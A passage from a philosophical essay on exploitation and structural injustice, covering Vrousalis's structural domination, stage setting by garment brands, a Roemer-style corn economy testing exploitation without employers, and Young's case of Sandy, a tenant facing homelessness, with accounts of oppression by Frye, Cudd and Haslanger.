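The objection does not apply to Zwolinski's definition, because on his account the exploiter is still a party to the exchange. Nor does it apply to McKeown's, because in her definition the gain goes to groups of people. The encyclopedia points out that both definitions are compatible with exploitation in particular deals, and says the same of Wollner's account, which also involves a person who takes unfair advantage of others. The objection applies only to the further claim that the structure also exploits.

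Wollner's reasons do not seem strong enough to support that further claim. If rules push factory owners into underpaying their workers, the rules are the right thing to reform, and workers are right to protest against them. But one can say this by calling the rules unjust, or by saying that they regularly lead people to exploit each other. If a law made shopkeepers cheat their customers, it would be a terrible law, but the shopkeepers would be the ones cheating. A system that works like this can reasonably be called "an exploitative system", and Kuch's three conditions give that phrase a fairly exact meaning.

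Non-agential groups differ in that they can gain. If the brand passes on its whole saving, shoppers as a group have the money that the workers should have had. But it is unclear whether they take it. Each shopper decides whether to buy a shirt, and some know why it is cheap, but shoppers did not together decide to pay too little for clothes. Those who don't know why it is cheap resemble the fortunate son in the previous section, who lives partly on a gain he did not ask for, while those who know resemble the exacting son. Malmqvist and Szigeti would not call either son an exploiter, but someone who thinks unfair gain is enough for exploitation would have to disagree.

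### Power without a plan

Many owners and brands may have power over the same workers without having agreed to use it together. Vrousalis's account of domination in *The Capitalist Cage* is meant to allow for this. He describes structural domination as a relation between dominators, the dominated and "regulators", which are agents, roles or norms that help to create or maintain one party's power over another.

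He adapts the rescue from a pit to show what a regulator adds. If the rescuer would have overcharged a man too, and a man could as easily have fallen in, the domination is only between the rescuer and the woman. In a second version, the rescuer finds the woman in the pit because somebody pushes women, and only women, into pits. Whoever pushes them is a regulator and makes the domination structural and sexist, even if the rescuer behaves exactly as he did in the first version.

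Vrousalis says that in a capitalist economy, capitalists dominate workers and the state is the chief regulator, because it enforces private ownership of factories and other means of production. Workers have to earn money to live, so they depend on people who will employ them only at a profit. Even a seamstress with a pleasant job and a considerate boss keeps that job only as long as employing her is profitable for him.

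A person can contribute causally to domination without being a regulator. Vrousalis imagines someone tripping over a wire and thereby causing the death of the leader of a feminist revolution, which allows patriarchy to survive. The accident helps patriarchy but is only clumsiness. A regulator's conduct must at least express the power relation, meaning that one can understand it as a move within the institution. A stricter standard would also require the regulator to be to blame, and Vrousalis does not choose between the two. The choice affects whether shoppers count as regulators, because buying a shirt at the market price is arguably a move within the institution that keeps the seamstress dependent, but most shoppers are hardly to blame for her dependence.

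Vrousalis describes a prison with 990 prisoners and 10 guards to show that the dominators need not act together. The cells have a few loopholes, and prisoners who squeeze through them become guards. Guards remain about 1 percent of the population throughout the prison's long existence, although nobody planned this. All 1,000 people could live in freedom without the prison, but the guards would be worse off, so they have an interest in keeping it.

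A guard who keeps order does not have to intend that the guards keep order together. He can do so for his own benefit while expecting, wrongly, that the guard next to him will neglect his duties. For the prison to continue, it is enough that:

1. each guard is self-interested,
2. what is good for the guards as a group is good for each of them,
3. each is able and willing to enforce the group's interest, and
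4. all of them know this.

The guards therefore have collective power without the shared intentions that made the father and son at home joint exploiters. In a second version, the guards and prisoners elect a warden to improve life for everyone. Electing the warden is a joint action, but keeping the prison going still isn't. Vrousalis thinks capitalist democracies are similar.

The example partly makes up for a weakness in Vrousalis's case of the three thugs, who resemble a gang more than most employers do. But it fits the garment trade only in part, because it is doubtful that the second condition holds for factory owners. Each owner gains by cutting wages before the others do, but once they have all cut wages, the brands get the savings and the owners are no better off than before. Owners might even welcome a law that raised wages in every factory at once, if it applied abroad too. Owners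 and brands do share an interest in workers having no way to make a living without them, and Vrousalis's condition holds more clearly for that interest.

Vrousalis is closer to the encyclopedia than to Wollner on the main objection to structural exploitation. He denies that structures themselves dominate anyone. A cathedral's roof may give one wall the power to support another without having that power itself, and property law can likewise give an owner power over his workers without itself having power over them. Saying that the law dominates them confuses what makes domination possible with the one who dominates. Since Vrousalis thinks of exploitation as domination for self-enrichment, the exploiters in his cage would also be people, even if none of them built it.

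He also denies that structural constraints make dominators unfree. Prison guards must follow rules about how to treat prisoners, but this does not put them in the prisoners' position. A factory owner who says he has no choice is partly right, since he can't pay $1.60 a shirt and stay in business. But he can usually sell the factory and live on the proceeds, while the seamstress has only her labour to sell.

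### Who keeps the workers' options poor

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone in the garment trade finds the unjust background already in place. Wenner and Gray (2026) argue in *Structural Injustice, Exploitation, and Static Non-Ideal Theory* that much of the philosophy of exploitation makes this assumption and is misleading as a result. They call the approach static non-ideal theory. Philosophers who use it recognise that the world is unjust but hold the injustice fixed, and ask how people should deal with each other in the meantime. Zwolinski, for instance, wrote in 2007 that he was asking what to do about sweatshops while keeping poverty and global inequality constant.

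On this view, sweatshops present the same puzzle as the domestic worker's job, since the workers consent and benefit. If critics demand too much, the company may go elsewhere and leave the workers with nothing. This worry affects even theories sympathetic to the workers. Jeremy Snyder, for example, proposes that employers should pay as close to a living wage as they can while still having a reason to hire in poor countries.

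Wenner and Gray reply with the case of a man who steals something another man needs, then offers to sell him some of it at the ordinary market price. The sale makes both better off, but only compared with a situation that the thief created. Wenner and Gray call this stage setting, which means using or committing injustice to manipulate the background conditions and so keep a stronger bargaining position. A company that helps to block laws that would let workers bargain for more is stage setting, even if it did not cause their poverty.

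When China was preparing a new labour contract law in 2007, the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai and the US-China Business Council warned that the proposed reforms would be "prohibitively expensive" and damage foreign investment. The final draft protected workers less than the earlier proposal. Multinationals based in the United States have also lobbied to keep trade privileges for countries that clearly violate international labour standards. Governments often create export processing zones intending not to enforce ordinary labour protections in them, which leaves workers exposed to long hours, unsafe buildings and strikebreaking.

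A tow-truck driver who overcharges a stranded motorist usually did not cause the breakdown and may never meet the motorist again, whereas large companies deal with the same populations for years. Low wages raise these companies' profits, and they can spend some of the profits on lobbying that helps keep wages low. In Wenner and Gray's terms, exploitation on this scale creates and maintains an advantage as well as taking it.

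Blaming only the factory owner would therefore be a mistake. Wenner and Gray acknowledge that corporations dictate the contracts that largely determine how sweatshop owners behave. The owners still help sustain the injustice, and any judgment of what they ought to do must consider both this and their limited choices. A theory focused mainly on what the owner owes his workers will offer little insight into the more powerful companies that write his contracts.

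Blaming nobody would also be a mistake. Competition may look impersonal from the factory floor, but some of the firms that benefit from it have worked hard to keep it that way. They belong in both columns of the table because they help create the workers' vulnerability and gain from it.

Wenner and Gray do not offer a theory of exploitation, and stage setting is not automatically exploitation. A politician who weakens labour law out of conviction and gains nothing from it may wrong the workers without exploiting them. Gilabert's account in *Exploitation, Solidarity, and Dignity* can connect stage setting to exploitation. He holds that an agent wrongfully exploits people by using its greater power to get them to benefit it more than they ought to, and that this sometimes includes making them less powerful. A brand that lobbies against unions and then buys shirts for $5 would fit this description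 well, even though it employs no seamstresses.

The argument is weaker against companies that have never lobbied. Wenner and Gray also count the pressure that investment decisions put on governments, even when no company asks for anything. A government may leave the minimum wage alone because it expects factories to move abroad after an increase. A large multinational that would leave has power over that government, even if it has never threatened to. But a small brand that buys a few thousand shirts a year has almost no such power. It pays the same price as everyone else, and if it passes on the full 40 cents to its customers, neither it nor they have done anything to keep the workers poor beyond buying and selling shirts. Calling the brand or its customers exploiters would mean accepting that gaining from the workers' low pay is enough for exploitation.

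## A model corn economy: exploitation without an employer

Garment workers have an employer. In *A General Theory of Exploitation and Class*, Roemer (1982) asked whether people can be exploited when nobody employs them, simply because others own something they need. Marxists had usually looked for exploitation in the workplace. In *Property relations vs. surplus value in Marxian exploitation*, Roemer (1994) summarises their view: workers are exploited when they work longer than it takes to produce the goods their wages can buy, and their employer keeps the difference.

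Roemer, an American economist, thought that exploitation does not require hiring. He argued this with simple imaginary economies, because one can remove the employer from them and leave everything else unchanged.

### Five people own the seed

The following example has the same structure as one of Roemer's, with rounder numbers. A thousand people live on corn. Each needs 1 corn a week (a corn could be a large sack) and stops working once he or she has it. There are two ways to produce it:

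- Farming takes 3 days' work per corn and needs no seed.
- A factory turns 1 seed corn and 1 day's work into 2 corn, one of which replaces the seed.

Land is free and everyone knows both methods, but there are only 500 seed corn.

If the seed is shared equally, each person has half a seed corn. Half a day in the factory turns it into 1 corn. Half of that replaces the seed, and half is left to eat. The other half corn they still need to eat takes a day and a half of farming, so everyone works 2 days a week.

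Suppose instead that five people own all the seed. They do no work, and they want as much corn as the seed can bring them. To use all of it, they need a total of 500 days of work a week from the other 995 people. A day on the farm brings in 1/3 corn, so nobody will work in the factory for less than that. At any higher wage, all 995 would want factory work and there would not be enough of it, so the people left out would offer to work for a little less. The wage therefore falls to 1/3 corn a day, and the 995 work 3 days a week whether they are in the factory or on the farm.

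The factory produces 500 corn a week after replacing the seed. About 167 of this goes to wages and the owners keep about 333, or about 67 each, though nobody has cheated or threatened anyone.

In Roemer's version, a bushel of corn takes 6 days on the farm or 3 in the factory, and there is enough seed for half the population. If everyone has an equal share of the seed, everyone works 4½ days. If a few people own the seed, everyone else works 6. He stresses that the owners profit only because seed is scarce and workers are not. In this section's example, if the five owned 5,000 seed corn, they would have to compete for workers. The wage would rise to 1 corn a day, the 995 would work one day a week, and the profit would disappear.

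### Loans in place of wages

Now suppose the law forbids hiring people but allows lending. A borrower takes 1 seed corn, works for a day and has 2 corn. If the interest is 2/3 corn, she repays 1 2/3 and keeps 1/3, which is what she would have earned by farming that day. If the interest were lower, everyone would want to borrow and people would outbid each other for the seed, and if it were higher, nobody would borrow.

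| Arrangement | Work done by each of the 995 | What each of the five gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of seed | 2 days | 1 corn, for 2 days' work |
| Five owners who hire | 3 days | About 67 corn, for no work |
| Five owners who lend | 3 days | About 67 corn, for no work |

The borrowers have no boss. They choose their own hours and own what they produce, minus what they owe, but they are no better off than the wage workers. Roemer proves the same equivalence between labour markets and credit markets in models with many goods, and shows that trade in goods alone can produce a similar pattern. He emphasises that this is a logical result and that real labour and credit markets differ in ways his models leave out.

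There can also be employers without exploitation. To adapt another of Roemer's examples, suppose everyone owns half a seed corn again, but 250 people do all the factory work. Each of them works for 2 days, using her own seed and that of three neighbours. She produces 2 corn beyond the seed, pays 1/3 corn to each neighbour and keeps 1. Each of the 750 neighbours farms for 2 days and gets 2/3 corn, which the payment brings up to 1. Most people live partly on profit from someone else's work, yet everyone works 2 days and eats 1 corn, just as they would if they all worked for themselves. Roemer says that if there is no exploitation when they work for themselves, there can't be any here. This seems right, and it suggests that the 995 are harmed by the ownership of the seed rather than by the wage contract.

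The five owners have more choice than the factory owner in the garment trade, who would go out of business if he alone paid a fair wage. An owner with 100 seed corn could pay 0.99 corn a day, almost three times the going wage, and still have 1 corn a week to live on. Competition among workers lets him pay only 1/3 corn a day, but nothing forces him to.

### Leaving with an equal share

Roemer tests for exploitation by imagining that a group leaves the economy and takes some property with it. Call the group S and everyone else S′. In his 1982 book, S is exploited by S′ if and only if:

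1. S would be better off in some alternative that we can conceive of as feasible,
2. S′ would be worse off in that alternative, and
3. S′ is in a relationship of dominance to S.

For capitalist exploitation, the alternative is that each group leaves with its own skills and an equal share per person of society's productive property. If z(S) is the total that the members of S get now and v(S) is the total they could get after leaving, the first two conditions are z(S) < v(S) and z(S′) > v(S′). The second condition is needed because a group might do badly for reasons that benefit nobody. For instance, if people produce more per head in smaller groups, splitting up could help both groups, and neither would have been exploiting the other.

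Roemer does not define dominance, adding only in a footnote that S′ should at least be preventing the alternative from coming about. He also used a more exact third condition, which requires that S′ would be worse off if S left with only what S already owns. Since S and S′ make up the whole society, this means that the supposed exploiters would lose by going off alone with their own property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Exploitation* point out that this condition appears in an article from the same year. It appears again in the definition that Roemer (1992) sets out to defend and amend in *Second Thoughts on Property Relations and Exploitation*.

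The 995 pass the first test, because with half a seed corn each they would work 2 days instead of 3. Each of the five would be worse off with half a seed corn, working 2 days for 1 corn instead of getting 67 without working. The five also seem to dominate the others in the footnote's sense, provided they are the ones who keep the seed from being shared. If the courts and the police do this without being asked, it is less clear that the five are preventing anything. If the 995 left with what they own, which is nothing, the five would have 500 seed corn and nobody else to work it. Even working seven days a week, they would get only 7 corn each. All the conditions hold, whether the owners hire workers or lend seed.

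The 995 would lose nothing by leaving, because they would farm for 3 days a week as before. The owners need the workers as a group, but no worker needs the owners, since one who is dismissed can go back to farming and be just as well off. This makes the case awkward for accounts of exploitation as domination, which are based on one person's power over another.

The verdict also depends on what people may take with them when they leave. Roemer defines feudal exploitation by letting a group leave with only its own property. Serfs would gain from this, since they would keep their family plots and stop working for the lord, but the 995 would not. Roemer thinks that when economists deny that competitive markets exploit anyone, they mean exploitation in the feudal sense. The two sides may therefore agree on every fact about the corn economy and disagree only about whether the five are entitled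 to their seed. The choice of baseline decides whether the 995 count as exploited, although it hardly affects the judgment of a bottle of water sold in the desert.

### A factory that needs no workers

The next variation is not one of Roemer's. Suppose the factory turns 1 seed corn into 2 without labour. The five owners now get all 500 corn it produces each week, or 100 each. The other 995 farm for 3 days a week, as before, but nobody hires them or lends them seed.

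An equal share of the seed corn would help the 995 even more than in the original version. Half a seed corn would bring each of them half a corn a week for no work, so they would need to farm for only a day and a half. The five would still be far worse off under equal shares, but if the 995 left without any seed corn, the five would still get 100 corn each.

| Condition | Factory with workers | Factory without workers |
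|---|---|---|
| The 995 would gain from an equal share | Yes, 1 day a week | Yes, 1½ days a week |
| The five would lose from an equal share | Yes | Yes |
| The five dominate the 995 | Probably | Unclear |
| The five would lose if the 995 left with what they own | Yes | No |

Under the more exact third condition, the case no longer counts as exploitation. The 995 may have a stronger complaint than before, since unequal ownership now makes each of them work an extra half day a week. But their complaint is that the owners keep the seed from them, not that the owners live off their work. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who suggested the dominance condition to Roemer, later distinguished exploitation from other economic oppression by whether the better-off depend on the labour of the worse-off.

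The undefined condition, dominance, gives a less certain result. The five still prevent the seed from being shared, which is the minimum Roemer requires in his footnote. But he also uses dominance to exclude the case of a rich island and a poor island that have no dealings with each other, and the owners and farmers are now almost in that position. A rich island could also prevent sharing by guarding its coast, so the minimum can't be enough for dominance.

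The more exact condition arguably makes exploitation start and stop too suddenly. Imagine a factory that needs 50 days' work a week to use all the seed, with wages of about 17 corn out of 500. If the 995 left, the five could use only 70 percent of the seed even by working every day, so they would lose and the condition would hold. When a machine takes over the last 50 days' work, the exploitation ends, though the 995 work 3 days a week before and after. The condition is good at showing whether the owners need other people at all. Judging how badly they exploit them also requires knowing how much of the owners' income depends on those people, and in this case most of it does not.

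### Exploiters without particular victims

In the wage version, the factory needs only the labour of 167 people. If the same 167 always do this work, the other 828 farm for themselves and never deal with an owner. They work 3 days a week like everyone else, and they would gain just as much from an equal share of the seed. Roemer says in a footnote that people in their position form a third class, and leaves open whether they are exploited.

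What philosophers call non-relational accounts of exploitation identify the exploited and the exploiters in an economy without specifying who exploits whom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roemer's account of unequal exchange and later work by Roberto Veneziani and Naoki Yoshihara are of this kind. They compare the labour people perform in the whole economy with the labour embodied in the goods they consume. People are exploited if they give more labour than they get back, and are exploiters if they get back more than they give.

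In the wage version, the 995 work 2,985 days a week, and the farm and factory together produce about 1,328 corn, so each corn takes an average of about 2¼ days of work. Each of the 995 works 3 days and receives 2¼ days' worth of corn. Each owner works no days and receives about 150 days' worth. In total, the five owners receive what the 995 give up, but which worker supports which owner can't be determined from these totals. That question may have no answer, especially if people work for a different owner every day.

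The 828 independent farmers' contribution to anyone else is harder to identify, because they eat all the corn they grow. They benefit the owners mainly by competing for factory jobs, which keeps the wage at 1/3. If exploiters must gain from what the exploited do, give or go without, one could argue that the owners gain from the farmers' willingness to work for low wages. This connection is much weaker than the one between an owner and the people in his factory.

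The automated factory causes further trouble for these accounts. If one again averages over all production, a unit of corn embodies about 2 days' work, so the farmers still give more labour than they get and the owners still get more than they give. But if one counts only the labour that the best available method requires, corn embodies none. The farmers are then exploited, but the owners are not exploiters, because they neither give nor receive any labour. Most of the formal theory rules this problem out by assumption. Yoshihara (2016), for example, assumes in *A progress report on Marxian economic theory* that nobody can produce anything without some labour.

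According to the encyclopedia, ordinary accusations of exploitation are probably closer to the transactional kind, because they tend to single out particular dealings, such as those between a multinational and sweatshop workers. It adds that non-relational accounts may still be useful for criticising whole economies, as long as nobody confuses the two. In the corn economy, both kinds of account apply to the workers and borrowers, who deal with the owners directly, but only a non-relational account has a clear way of including everyone else.

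### Whether dominance is an afterthought

Roemer added dominance to handle cases his other two conditions get wrong. One is the pair of islands, and another is a disabled person who needs very costly care, which the rest of society pays for. If everyone took an equal share and left, this person would be worse off and the rest better off, so the first two conditions count the person as an exploiter. Roemer replies that the others dominate the disabled person, because they decide what care to provide.

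Veneziani (2008), in *Exploitation, inequality, and power*, finds this unsatisfactory. Roemer includes dominance in some of his writings and omits it in others, and he describes the cases it excludes as "pathological". Veneziani points out that welfare benefits and child support are not pathological. He also collects examples from other critics. Philippe van Parijs imagines someone who lives austerely on the interest from a small amount of capital, less than an equal share. This person is exploited by Roemer's first two conditions, though it is hard to see by whom. Jon Elster imagines rich puritans who became thrifty because their spendthrift neighbours set them a bad example.

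The more exact condition is harder to criticize as vague, but it does not exclude all of these cases. It excludes the islands, since neither would be affected if the other disappeared. It does not exclude the disabled person, who would be much worse off if everyone else left, or the puritans, if they still need the bad example to stay thrifty.

Elster thinks the problem is that comparisons with an imagined alternative can't show what causes what, and Veneziani agrees. The puritans would be poorer without their neighbours, but they don't take advantage of them. Veneziani therefore thinks that some notion of power has to be part of the definition, not added later to repair it. His objection is serious for anyone who wants a complete definition. It matters less for the verdict on the automated factory, which needs only the weaker claim that people can't exploit others if they would be no worse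 off without them.

If Veneziani is right about power, though, even the original corn economy is a doubtful case of exploitation. Roemer's models usually include some way of living without the owners, such as the farm, which is an equally good option for the 995. As van Parijs observes, people in these models are compelled to work for others only in the sense that they have no better option.

### Where the seed came from

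Nothing so far explains how the five came to own the seed. Perhaps they stole it. Or perhaps everyone once had half a seed corn, and 995 people gave theirs to five musicians in return for a week of concerts. The working week, the wage and the result of every test are the same in both stories.

Roemer's view of such cases seems to have shifted. In his 1982 book, he says that even wealth from skill or frugality can make its owner a capitalist exploiter. In *Should Marxists be Interested in Exploitation?* (1985), he proposes to define exploitation as the distributional consequences of an unjust inequality in productive property, which makes the main question when such an inequality is unjust. In an example from his 1992 paper, Andrea has a big machine and Bob has a small one, with which he could support himself. Andrea hires Bob to work her machine, which lets him earn his living in less time,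 and she lives on the profit. Roemer considers Bob exploited, but says this "depends upon the injustice of the initial distribution".

On this later view, the musicians do not exploit anyone if they are entitled to the seed, and some philosophers would reject the view for that reason. In Vrousalis's example, the rescuer seemed to exploit the woman in the pit no matter how she got there. If so, Roemer is wrong to make exploitation depend on an earlier injustice.

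The comparison is not decisive, because the woman can't get out of the pit without her rescuer, while the 995 can always farm. When people have a tolerable alternative, it is much less obvious that they can be exploited despite a fair history. If someone sold his seed for a week of music and now regrets it, the musicians could reasonably say that he got what he agreed to.

They could not say this to his children. A child who inherits no seed never heard the concerts but still works 3 days a week, while the musicians' children live on the interest. Roemer thinks inequalities of property mostly come from robbery or from morally arbitrary factors such as luck, and that both deny people equal opportunities. So he can find an injustice in the second generation even if nobody ever acted unjustly. But the injustice is in who owns what, and the musicians' children need not have done anything to bring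 it about.

### An inequality or a wrong

A more general complaint is that Roemer has described an unfair distribution and called it exploitation. He more or less agrees, concluding that the Marxist theory's lasting value was to draw attention to unequal ownership, and that unequal exchanges of labour do not matter much in themselves. In one of his examples, which Veneziani discusses, Karl has little capital and modest tastes. He lends his capital to Adam, who is richer and likes to work, and lives on the interest. If exploitation is measured by labour, Karl exploits Adam, which seems the wrong way round. Roemer uses such cases to argue that exploitation should be judged by property instead.

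Veneziani denies that exploitation is only unequal ownership. Roemer's basic models do not allow people to save. Suppose the five owners in the corn economy can save, and each eats 1 corn a week and plants the rest of their profit. If the wage stays at 1/3, they will have about 3,800 seed corn after four weeks, more than the 995 could work even at 3 days each. The owners then have to compete for workers, and the wage rises to 1 corn a day. The five still own all the seed, but it earns them nothing, and dividing it equally would no longer help anyone else.

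In this example exploitation ends because seed becomes plentiful. Veneziani proves that it can also disappear in a model where productive property stays scarce. People in the model can save, and they want to do as little work as possible over their lives. If they do not mind whether they work now or later, the poor gradually work less and the rich gradually work more, and in the limit nobody gives more labour than they get back, though wealth remains unequal. If people prefer to put work off, exploitation can last, but Veneziani doubts that a moral theory of exploitation should depend on impatience. He claims to have shown only that unequal ownership is not sufficient for lasting exploitation, not that it can never produce it.

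Yoshihara's survey offers a better defence of counting labour than Roemer gives. Income and free time largely determine how far people can pursue the lives they value, and unequal exchange of labour reflects inequalities in both. An economy without unequal exchange would pay everyone in proportion to what they contribute. On this view, the figure of 3 days' work for 2¼ days' worth of corn measures something that matters morally, whether or not anyone has behaved badly.

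Even so, the figure isn't enough to establish a wrong. If a farmer grows an extra corn every week and gives it to a friend who prefers to sleep, he works 6 days for 1 corn, and the friend gets a corn for nothing. Veneziani makes the same point about voluntary transfers of labour in general. The friend differs from a seed owner in why he receives the corn. The farmer could stop giving it to his friend at any time without losing anything he needs. The owner collects 2/3 corn in interest because he controls seed that others could have used, and whether he takes unfair advantage of them depends on whether he was entitled to keep it from them.

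## A tenant who cannot find a home: injustice without a wrongdoer

It is less clear in a housing shortage than in the corn economy who owns the thing that everyone else needs. In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, the American political theorist Iris Marion Young (2003) tells the story of Sandy, a single mother who rents an apartment in the centre of an American city with her two children. A developer buys the building to turn it into condominiums, which are apartments sold rather than rented, and Sandy has to leave.

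At first she doesn't mind much, because the building is falling apart, she thinks the rent is too high, and she spends more than three hours a day on buses to and from the suburban mall where she works as a sales clerk. But most of the homes near the mall are single-family houses, and the few apartments are very expensive. Most suburban apartments in her price range are on the other side of the city. In the city, she finds few decent ones in areas where she thinks her children would be safe. An agent goes out of his way to help her. She applies for a housing subsidy and learns that the wait is about two years.

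Everything Sandy can afford is a long bus ride from work, so she uses her savings for the down payment on a car. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom apartment 45 minutes' drive from the mall. She plans to give her children the only bedroom and use a sofa bed herself. Then she learns that the landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent, as landlords there typically do. She can't pay it, and she may soon be homeless.

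### How lawful choices add up

Nobody in the story wants Sandy to be homeless, and everyone more or less follows accepted rules. Their choices still combine to leave her without a home:

1. Well-paid young professionals want to live near the centre, so investors have a reason to finance the conversion of old buildings.
2. Sandy's landlord accepts a developer's offer.
3. Many families prefer the suburbs, where schools and shops improve as they arrive. The neighbourhoods they leave have less money and become less safe, which gives other families a reason to follow.
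4. Planners long ago chose the routes of highways and rail lines, which now limit which homes are within reach of which jobs.
5. Landlords ask for large deposits, presumably to protect themselves against unpaid rent.

Sandy contributes a little too. She looks in the suburbs partly because other people consider them better places to live, and this shared preference helps make them too expensive for her.

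Young calls the result a structural injustice. A social structure, in her sense, consists of positions such as tenant, landlord and zoning official, together with the rules, resources and physical surroundings that determine what people in each position can do. People keep the structure going by acting within it, often with results that none of them intended.

Suppose 100 families in a city need a cheap apartment, and there are exactly 100 such apartments. Ten landlords then each sell one to a developer. The ten families who have to leave look for another, and some outbid families whose leases are ending. In the end ten families have no home, but they may not be the ten who had to leave, and nobody can work out which sale left which family without one.

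Young thinks, roughly, that none of these people should be blamed for the shortage because nobody can separate the effects of one person's actions from those of everyone else's. But if one of the landlords had refused to sell, nine families would have gone without a home instead of ten. By selling, he made the shortage worse by one apartment, even if no particular family can hold him to account for it. Young also gives a better reason not to blame him, which is that neither law nor custom expects landlords to turn down a good offer or to find their tenants another home.

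### Neither her own fault nor bad luck

Sandy has a steady job, puts up with pettiness at work and spends most of her free time with her children. In *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011, Young considers the objection that Sandy should have learned a better-paid trade before having them. Barry and Ferracioli (2013) report in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* that Young accepts that Sandy's past choices contributed to her difficulties but thinks they are "not very relevant to the judgment of injustice". For Young, that judgment depends on whether anyone should be in such a vulnerable position. The example of the 100 families supports her. If Sandy had saved more, she would have got an apartment and another family would have missed out, so the same number of families would still have gone without a home.

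Young also denies that Sandy is merely unlucky, like someone struck by lightning. She argues that a shortage of decent, affordable homes is predictable in a city with a healthy capitalist economy and no large-scale non-profit housing. We can also predict that lightning will strike some people every year, so the more important difference is that people cause the housing shortage and could change the rules that produce it.

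Even so, a social cause does not by itself make a harm unjust. In a chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection, Jonathan Wolff distinguishes structural harm from structural injustice and thinks we need an identifiable reason to call a particular harm unjust. Young's reason is mainly that Sandy lacks something basic to a minimally decent life because of social causes that are not her fault. Young knows some people will disagree, and for most of the lecture she simply assumes the situation is unjust. Estlund (2020) uses the name "the culprit problem" for the underlying difficulty of explaining how something can be wrong if there are no culprits.

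Young thinks we should blame, and in some way punish, landlords who fail to maintain their buildings and banks that refuse to lend in certain neighbourhoods. Sandy's old building was in poor repair, so her landlord may have wronged her. But if he had kept it in perfect condition and then sold it, she would still have faced the same search for a home.

### Which forms of oppression fit Sandy

Young argues that no single definition of oppression can cover everything that women, Black Americans, old people, disabled people and others have complained of. She describes five forms, and counts a group as oppressed if it suffers at least one.

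| Form | What it means | Does it fit Sandy? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | The results of one group's labour steadily go to benefit another group | Perhaps, as an employee and as a tenant |
| Marginalization | The labour system cannot or will not use some people, who lose any useful part in social life | Not while she has her job |
| Powerlessness | People have to take orders and rarely give any, and have little chance to use their own judgment | Yes, at work |
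| Cultural imperialism | A dominant group treats its own experience and culture as the norm, so that others seem deviant or go unnoticed | Not clearly |
| Violence | Members of a group have to fear attacks because of who they are | No |

Young's definition of exploitation is broader than the Marxist one. It covers wage labour as well as farming systems in which women produce goods that men take to market, and the men often keep all the income. She thinks it may also cover menial service jobs in the United States that employers tend to fill with Black and Latino workers. She calls the transfer from one group to another steady because the group that gains becomes richer and more powerful, which helps keep the transfer going.

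For this reason she criticises Roemer's definition, which she thinks draws attention to the distribution of goods and away from the institutions that produce it. She argues that redistributing goods cannot end exploitation if the process of transfer continues. This is true of the corn economy if we share out only the corn, because the five owners would make the same profit the following week. But the criticism is a little unfair to Roemer, who wanted to share out the seed as well.

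Sandy may well be exploited in Young's sense while she is a tenant. Every month she pays part of her earnings to the owner of a home she needs. She gets housing in return, so it matters whether the rent is fair, and a high rent for a crumbling building is plausibly unfair.

Her homelessness is much harder to describe in the same way. A landlord gets no rent from a woman he turns away. When her old landlord sells the building, his money comes from the developer, who hopes to recover it from the condominium buyers. In her chapter of the same collection, McKeown observes that landlords do not benefit from homelessness but do benefit from high rents, which price poor people out. Landlords therefore gain mainly from tenants who manage to pay. At most, people like Sandy help landlords by competing for apartments, which keeps rents high, much as the independent farmers in the corn economy helped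 the seed owners by keeping wages low.

Powerlessness fits Sandy better than the other forms, but it mainly describes her position as a sales clerk. She would still take orders all day if she had a good apartment near the mall. Marginalization describes what may happen next, since it is hard to keep a job without a home. Cultural imperialism arguably applies because a suburb full of single-family houses makes one kind of household the norm, but it is a stretch to describe Sandy's inability to afford the deposit that way.

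None of the five forms of oppression quite captures Sandy's lack of a home, but her situation is no less unjust for that. In the 2011 book, Young says that a structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities. Sandy's situation fits this description even if she isn't oppressed. Khader likewise thinks that some structural injustices, such as climate change, are probably not forms of oppression.

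### Whether oppression needs someone on the other side

The case for calling Sandy oppressed is stronger on Marilyn Frye's account. In 1983, Frye compared an oppressed person to a bird in a cage. As Khader explains, someone who looks at a single bar will miss that it is part of a cage. Each obstacle Sandy meets seems minor on its own, and she deals with each one sensibly, but dealing with one makes the next one worse. The apartments are too far from her job, so she buys a car, and then she can't pay the deposit because she bought the car.

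Obstacles can restrict people without oppressing them. Traffic rules, for example, restrict everyone's movements, but everyone benefits from them. Frye's definition of oppression, which Bascara (2020) quotes in *Towards a Unified Theory of Oppression*, requires barriers that hold back members of one group and subordinate them to another. The people outside Frye's cage are therefore better off, though they need not have built it. A deposit rule formally applies to everyone, but it stops only people without savings.

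Cudd's four conditions (a harm, a group that suffers it, coercion and someone who benefits) set a stricter test. In Sandy's case the harm is obvious, but coercion is less so, since nobody forced her to buy a car. Cudd holds, however, that institutions can also coerce people by unfairly limiting their choices compared with those of other groups. If the housing market does this, Sandy's choices do not show that she accepted the result freely. The owners of existing homes and the buyers of the new condominiums plausibly benefit.

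The condition about groups causes more trouble, because Cudd requires that the group be identifiable independently of its oppression. Women and Black Americans meet this requirement, but it is hard to see what people who can't afford a home have in common apart from that. Bascara objects that the condition excludes the poor. In a footnote, Cudd concedes that it would need rephrasing for the working class, since workers form a class because of how they are oppressed. Without such a change, Sandy might count as oppressed because she is a woman, while a single father with the same wage, the same number of children and no savings might not. This seems arbitrary if the same deposit keeps both of them from getting a home.

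Sally Haslanger distinguishes two kinds of oppression that other accounts tend to conflate. In agent oppression, a person misuses power to harm people unjustly. In structural oppression, practices and institutions put a group at an unjust disadvantage, and there may be no oppressor. A landlord who turns Sandy away because he dislikes single mothers oppresses her himself, but if he turns her away because she can't pay the usual deposit, any oppression is structural. Bascara thinks Haslanger's account counts too much as oppression, which is a risk for any account on which institutions can oppress people without an oppressor.

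In her chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection, Haslanger gives three reasons why people keep unjust structures going. Following the usual practice makes their actions understandable to others, the practice gives some people the power to maintain it, and material conditions are hard to change. None of these requires malice. A landlord may ask for three months' rent just because that's what landlords do, and a highway is hard to move.

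All these accounts allow oppression without a perpetrator, but most still involve someone who is better off, such as Young's privileged groups or Cudd's beneficiaries. Cudd's 1994 paper reserved the word "oppressor" for people who know what their actions do, but her later view seems broader. A review of her 2006 book *Analyzing Oppression* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that she thinks people can belong to an oppressor group without knowing it. A couple who buy one of the new condominiums might then belong to such a group without having heard of Sandy.

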